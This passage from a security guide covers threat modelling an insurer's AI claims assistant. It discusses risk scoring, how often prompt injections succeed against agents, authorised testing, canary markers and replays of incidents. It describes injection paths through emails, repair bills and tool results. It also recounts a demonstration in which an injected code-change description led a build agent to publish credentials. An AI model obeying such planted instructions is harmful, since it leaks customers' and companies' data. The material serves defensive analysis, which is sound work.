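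The value of M needs care because it multiplies the whole sum, so strong protection can take the result below the CVSS score, which OWASP calls a "baseline risk floor". One example with a CVSS score of 9.4 has an AIVSS score of 9.9, which strong protection would reduce to 6.6. No finding with strong protection can score above 6.7, which is "Medium". OWASP reserves the M value for strong protection for measures that someone has validated and that work consistently under real conditions. An email filter wouldn't qualify. Adaptive attackers have defeated many published filters, so a filter can lower a path's score but doesn't eliminate the path.

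OWASP warns that AIVSS scores only indicate a ranking. The step from 5 to 6 may not represent the same increase in harm as the step from 9 to 10, so averaging scores is meaningless, and teams should treat 9.4 and 9.7 as equal. However, the AIVSS formula adds and multiplies ranked scores of the same kind. *AIVSS Maturity and Prioritization*, a page from a third-party tool, treats CVSS scores as ranked labels and only sorts and groups them.

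A simpler approach is to estimate how many attacks will succeed in a year and multiply that number by the loss from each. The result is an expected annual loss, which the insurer can compare with the cost of a repair. The estimates may be poor, but anyone can see them and challenge them.

| Method | What it rates | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| CVSS 4 | The severity of one flaw | How often attackers try and succeed |
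| AIVSS 0.8 | The severity of a flaw in an agent | How often attackers try and succeed; the size of the loss in money |
| Expected loss | One attack path in one company | Harm that nobody can express in money |

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group backed by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, has drafted another scheme. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* reports that the scheme rates jailbreaks from 0 to 3 on four questions. The most important is how much an attacker gains over what existing tools offer. The scheme rates ways around a model's safeguards, so it can't rank paths through the insurer's systems. The Forum is taking comments until 21 December and advises against relying on the draft before then.

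### How often attacks succeed

One way to estimate likelihood is to count past incidents. OWASP first used incident data in the 2026 edition of its list of LLM risks. Help Net Security's *OWASP 2026 LLM Top 10* (2026) reports that practitioners' votes made up 75 per cent of the ranking, and data from 6,639 incidents made up the rest. Prompt injection stayed in first place even though the incident data contained few cases of it. OWASP calls this a "defense effect", meaning that companies work so hard to block prompt injection that few successful attacks get recorded.

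That may be right, but the numbers would look the same if companies often failed to notice the attacks. An insurer that has never recorded a prompt injection therefore shouldn't set the likelihood of one close to zero. Voters also ranked misinformation near the bottom, although it was near the top in the incident data.

Benchmarks measure attack success directly. Zheng and colleagues tested seven agents on 750 tasks in food delivery, in-store services and online travel booking. The attacks succeeded in 25 to 60 per cent of tasks, depending on the agent. An attack counted as successful if the agent broke the targeted safety rule, such as protecting a user's personal data. A language model judged the results, and two people checked each verdict, correcting fewer than 5 per cent.

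The rates varied greatly with the attacker's access. When the attack was in the user's own request, four agents failed in more than 40 per cent of the in-store tasks. When it was in content the agent came across, such as a product description, Claude Haiku 4.5 failed in 16 per cent of the in-store tasks and Gemini 3 Flash in 14 per cent. Attackers who could alter tool results or the agent's governing instructions succeeded more than 80 per cent of the time against four of the seven agents.

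The last result matters for the conversion server (E4) because everything it returns, including the text of an outsider's attachment, is a tool result. The model might therefore treat hidden text in a repair bill as more trustworthy than the same text in the body of an email. Zheng and colleagues didn't test this, but the insurer could easily do so.

These percentages can't go straight into the register because the seven agents include older and smaller models and the tasks had nothing to do with insurance. The choice of model can also matter more than any other factor, as shown by the gap between GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.5 in the tests by Peters-Gill and colleagues.

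The team should also check what each percentage measures. Zheng and colleagues report the share of tasks in which an attack worked. They set the agents' temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words, to zero, so repeating an attack would mostly have produced the same answer. Their results therefore don't show how much an attacker gains by trying again. Lupinacci and colleagues counted models, so their results don't show how often any one model would run the malware.

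### What repetition does to a small chance

Snyk cites research by Anthropic on browser agents, according to which even a success rate of about 1 per cent is a meaningful risk when many people use the agent. The arithmetic is straightforward. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

| Chance per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
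|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | Almost 100% |
| 10% | 65% | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |

An outsider can send 100 emails in an afternoon at almost no cost, so a success rate of 1 per cent would still leave the insurer with little protection.

Attempts are rarely independent, though, and the real chance can be lower or higher. Suppose one wording in ten works 10 per cent of the time and the others never work. The average success rate is still 1 per cent. An attacker who picks one wording at random and sends it 100 times will almost certainly succeed if it is one that can work and will fail otherwise, so the overall chance is about 10 per cent instead of 63. An attacker who tries 100 different wordings has a 63 per cent chance again.

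An attacker who learns from each reply can do better than that. The assistant answers its email, so T1 can see which requests it refused and change the next one. The insurer can lower the chance of success again by noticing the failed attempts and blocking the sender, but T1 can switch to another address. If T1 has a copy of the model to practise on, the insurer may see only the attempt that works.

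The register should estimate the chance that an attacker succeeds over a whole campaign. A single-attempt success rate is useful evidence for that estimate if the team also records the number of attempts, the model version and whether the attacker could adapt.

### Ranking three paths

The table below applies the expected-loss method to three of the six theft paths before any repairs. All the numbers are invented, and each stolen record is assumed to cost the insurer £100.

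| Path | Attackers per year | Chance that each succeeds | Records stolen each time | Loss each time | Expected loss per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T1-E2-X1 (outsider, email) | 4 | 10% | 2,000 | £200,000 | £80,000 |
| T2-E1-X2 (customer, chat) | 2 | 10% | 500 | £50,000 | £10,000 |
| T4-E4-X3 (conversion server) | 0.02 | 80% | 20,000 | £2,000,000 | £32,000 |

Anyone can send an email, so the first path attracts the most attackers. Customers have to log in, which deters some attackers and makes the rest easier to catch. Someone takes over the conversion server only once in fifty years, but the records then leave over a connection the insurer expects to be busy, so the theft goes on longer.

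The outsider's path comes first, the conversion server second and the customer's path last. The weakest number is probably the 0.02, because the insurer knows little about its supplier's security. If a takeover happened once in ten years instead of once in fifty, the result would change:

| Change to the estimates | T1-E2-X1 | T2-E1-X2 | T4-E4-X3 | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | £80,000 | £10,000 | £32,000 | T1, T4, T2 |
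| Server takeover once in ten years | £80,000 | £10,000 | £160,000 | T4, T1, T2 |
| Outsider succeeds 1% of the time | £8,000 | £10,000 | £32,000 | T4, T2, T1 |
| All success rates a tenth as high | £8,000 | £1,000 | £3,200 | T1, T4, T2 |

The top two paths swap places if a takeover happens more often than once in twenty years. Nobody at the insurer can say whether the supplier is above or below that rate, so the team should treat the two paths as equally urgent. The last row shows that an error affecting every path equally, such as overestimating how easily the model is fooled, doesn't change the order, so the team can spend its time on the estimates that differ between paths.

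Many companies rate likelihood and impact from 1 to 5 and multiply the two. Suppose the insurer's staff give the outsider's path a likelihood of 4 and an impact of 3, the customer's path 3 and 2, and the server's path 1 and 5. The server now comes last, although its expected loss is more than three times that of the customer's path:

| Path | Product with labels 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | Product with labels 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 |
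|---|---|---|
| T1-E2-X1 | 4 × 3 = 12 | 8 × 4 = 32 |
| T2-E1-X2 | 3 × 2 = 6 | 4 × 2 = 8 |
| T4-E4-X3 | 1 × 5 = 5 | 1 × 16 = 16 |

Switching from one set of labels to the other makes the last two paths change places, much as the two file servers did, even though both sets put the levels in the same order and the staff's judgements are the same. The labels work well for sorting paths into rough groups, but multiplying them treats an arbitrary choice of numbers as a measurement.

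Expected yearly loss doesn't show how much a single incident would cost. One incident on the server's path would cost £2 million, which might matter more to the insurer than the path's yearly average. Microsoft warned about this problem, so the register should show the loss from one incident next to the expected yearly loss.

Repairs don't have to follow the ranking exactly. Limiting outgoing email to the address on the claim file is cheap and closes the outsider's path, so the insurer can do it straight away, wherever that path ranks. Limiting the record lookup closes the customer's path but only slows T4. At 300 claims a day with one record each, T4 would still collect 20,000 records in about 67 days. Limiting the lookup therefore reduces the loss on the server's path only if someone notices the theft sooner.

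### Testing a listed path

An authorised test can show whether a path in the register exists. The team should get written permission that names the systems, the dates and the people who can stop the test, and should run the test on a copy of the assistant with invented customers. AI companies' own test agents have broken into outside organisations by mistake, so the copy shouldn't be able to connect to anything outside the test. For T4's path, the insurer can set up its own fake conversion server instead of using the supplier's.

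It is best to test each step of the path separately. For T1-E2-X1, the steps are:

| Step | Test | Result that would refute the path |
|---|---|---|
| The email reaches the context | Send a marked sentence and look for it in the stored context | The sentence never appears |
| The model follows the instruction | Send many different instructions | None |
| The lookup returns another customer's record | Call the tool directly with another customer's number | The tool or database refuses |
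| The reply reaches the outsider | Ask the mail tool to answer an unknown address | The tool refuses |

Three of these tests have a clear answer, and a developer can run them without fooling the model. If the database denies access to another customer's record, the path is closed for A1, however persuasive the email is. The team should still check that the same limit applies to stolen credentials.

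The second test can confirm the path but not refute it. If 100 attempts all fail, the true success rate could still be 3 per cent, because an attack with that rate would fail 100 times in a row about 5 per cent of the time. As a rule of thumb, after n failures and no successes, the rate could be as high as 3/n. For the 949 failed attacks on GPT-5.5 in the tests by Peters-Gill and colleagues, that limit is about 0.3 per cent. An attacker with that success rate would have a 95 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 1,000 independent attempts. The limit applies only to attacks like those tested.

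The path's test result should therefore include the counts, such as "no success in 100 attempts", the date and the model version. If an attack works, the team should also report whether anyone noticed it and how long it took them to stop it. *SoK* proposes "Time-to-Contain" as a measure for agents. The insurer needs this number to estimate how many records an attacker could take.

### Planting harmless markers

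Exercises on listed paths can't reveal an arrow that nobody has drawn. For that, the team can plant markers, which are unique pieces of harmless text, and see where they turn up. The earlier checks on hidden text in bills, restricted wiki pages and the assistant's notes all worked this way. A fuller set covers each trust boundary in both directions:

| Marker | Where to look for it | What a find would mean |
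|---|---|---|
| An invented customer with a unique email address | Outgoing email, chat replies, requests to the conversion server | Records leave through that exit point |
| An unusual claim number in one customer's notes | Other customers' sessions | The assistant shares notes between customers |
| A made-up rule on a draft wiki page | Answers to customers | The index includes pages that staff haven't approved |
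| A key that opens nothing, stored on the host | Attempts to use it | Someone or something has read the host's credentials |

Numbers and addresses make better markers than sentences because the model might rephrase or translate a sentence. The team shouldn't conclude that a boundary holds just because a marker hasn't appeared, since the assistant may have passed on the information in other words, or nobody may have done anything yet that would move the marker.

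Some markers can stay in place after the test. If a message arrives at the invented customer's address, someone has used that record, and the insurer learns of a possible theft that its logs may have missed. The register should list all the markers so that staff don't pay the invented customer's claims or include them in statistics. The assistant can't access the register, so an attacker who gets in through the assistant can't read the list.

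### Replaying known incidents

The team can also test the register against an attack that worked elsewhere by looking for a row that matches each step. If a row is missing, either the insurer's system is different or the register is incomplete.

The register mostly passes this test for EchoLeak, because it has rows for the outsider, the inbound email, the customer records and the chat reply. It is still worth checking whether the chat window loads images from outside addresses, since the rows for X2 don't cover this.

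In a demonstration, Snyk built an agent that helps software developers when an automated build fails. The agent could read the build log and post a comment on a public page. An attacker proposed a code change whose description told the agent to copy any keys and passwords from the log into its comment. The agent did so, publishing cloud, payment and code-hosting credentials. The tools for reading the log and posting the comment both worked as intended, and the agent had permission to use them.

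Most of the steps have counterparts at the insurer. The description corresponds to a repair bill, and the public comment to an outgoing email. But the register has no asset row for logs, even though the assistant's logs contain copies of customers' data. The claims assistant can't read them, so this attack wouldn't work today. It would be possible if the insurer gave an agent access to the logs to investigate faults, so the team should add them to the asset table now.

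Replays need only a published report and an hour of discussion. They cover only attacks that someone has found and described, and a team that has just read about an attack can easily believe it would have predicted that attack. Someone who didn't help fill in the register should therefore match the attack to it and point to the exact row for each step.

### Having a second team map the same system

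A second team can find mistakes that the first team doesn't know to look for. It should get the same documents and access to the same people, but it shouldn't see the existing register. Before the second team starts, both teams need to agree on when two paths count as the same, for example if they share an actor, entry point, asset and exit point.

The comparison measures correctness, the share of a team's listed paths that are real, and completeness, the share of all real paths that the team found. Correctness is fairly easy to measure because the teams can test every path they disagree about. Completeness is harder because nobody has a list of all the real paths.

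Biologists face a similar problem when they estimate how many fish live in a lake, and their method works here too. Suppose the first team lists 22 paths, of which 20 are real. The second team finds 15 real paths, and 12 of these are also on the first team's list. The second team has thus found 12 of the first team's 20, or 60 per cent. If it finds 60 per cent of all real paths, its 15 paths suggest a total of 25:

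N ≈ a × b / m = 20 × 15 / 12 = 25

Here a and b are the numbers of real paths each team found, and m is the number both found. The first team's correctness is 20/22, or 91 per cent, and its estimated completeness is 20/25, or 80 per cent. Together the teams have found 23 of the estimated 25 real paths, so about two are probably still missing.

The estimate assumes that the teams work independently and that every path is equally easy to find, but neither is quite true. Both teams will probably find the email path, and both may overlook a shared password that no document mentions. This makes the overlap too large and the estimated total too small, so the team should treat 25 as a minimum. Choosing people with different backgrounds helps, since a claims handler and a network engineer at the insurer would probably miss different things.

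An automated scanner or a language model could serve as the second team if the insurer measures it the same way. Without figures for false alarms and missed paths, which Leath and Huang's scanner still lacks, nobody can tell how far to trust a clean result. If the first team already used a model to draft its list, running the same model again isn't an independent check. Giving a model the architecture documents also exposes much of what the register is meant to keep secret, so the insurer should choose a model whose operator it would trust with them.

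### Whether a register reduces incidents

An accurate register makes no difference if nobody acts on it. Manadhata and colleagues offer some evidence that acting on such information works. The Sasser worm spread through a flaw in a Windows service that anyone could connect to in Windows 2000 and Windows XP. Microsoft had already restricted that service to local administrators in Windows Server 2003 to reduce the attack surface, and the worm didn't affect that version. A similar restriction protected Windows XP and Windows Server 2003 against another worm, Zotob.

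In both cases, closing an entry point stopped an attack that nobody had foreseen. Manadhata and colleagues call this evidence anecdotal, and it concerns a software maker closing entry points. It doesn't show that companies that keep a register close more entry points than companies that don't. Snyk calls threat modelling the best defence for AI agents, but supports this by demonstrating attacks that a good threat model would reveal, not by comparing companies.

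These examples, the survey, the bulletins and the benchmarks don't measure whether keeping a register reduces incidents. A study of this would have to follow similar companies with and without a register. It couldn't just count reported incidents, because a company with planted markers and better logs will notice attacks that it used to miss, so its count may rise even as its systems become safer. Until such a study exists, the insurer can measure, for example, how many confirmed paths to customers' records are open each month and how long each one stays open after the team finds it.
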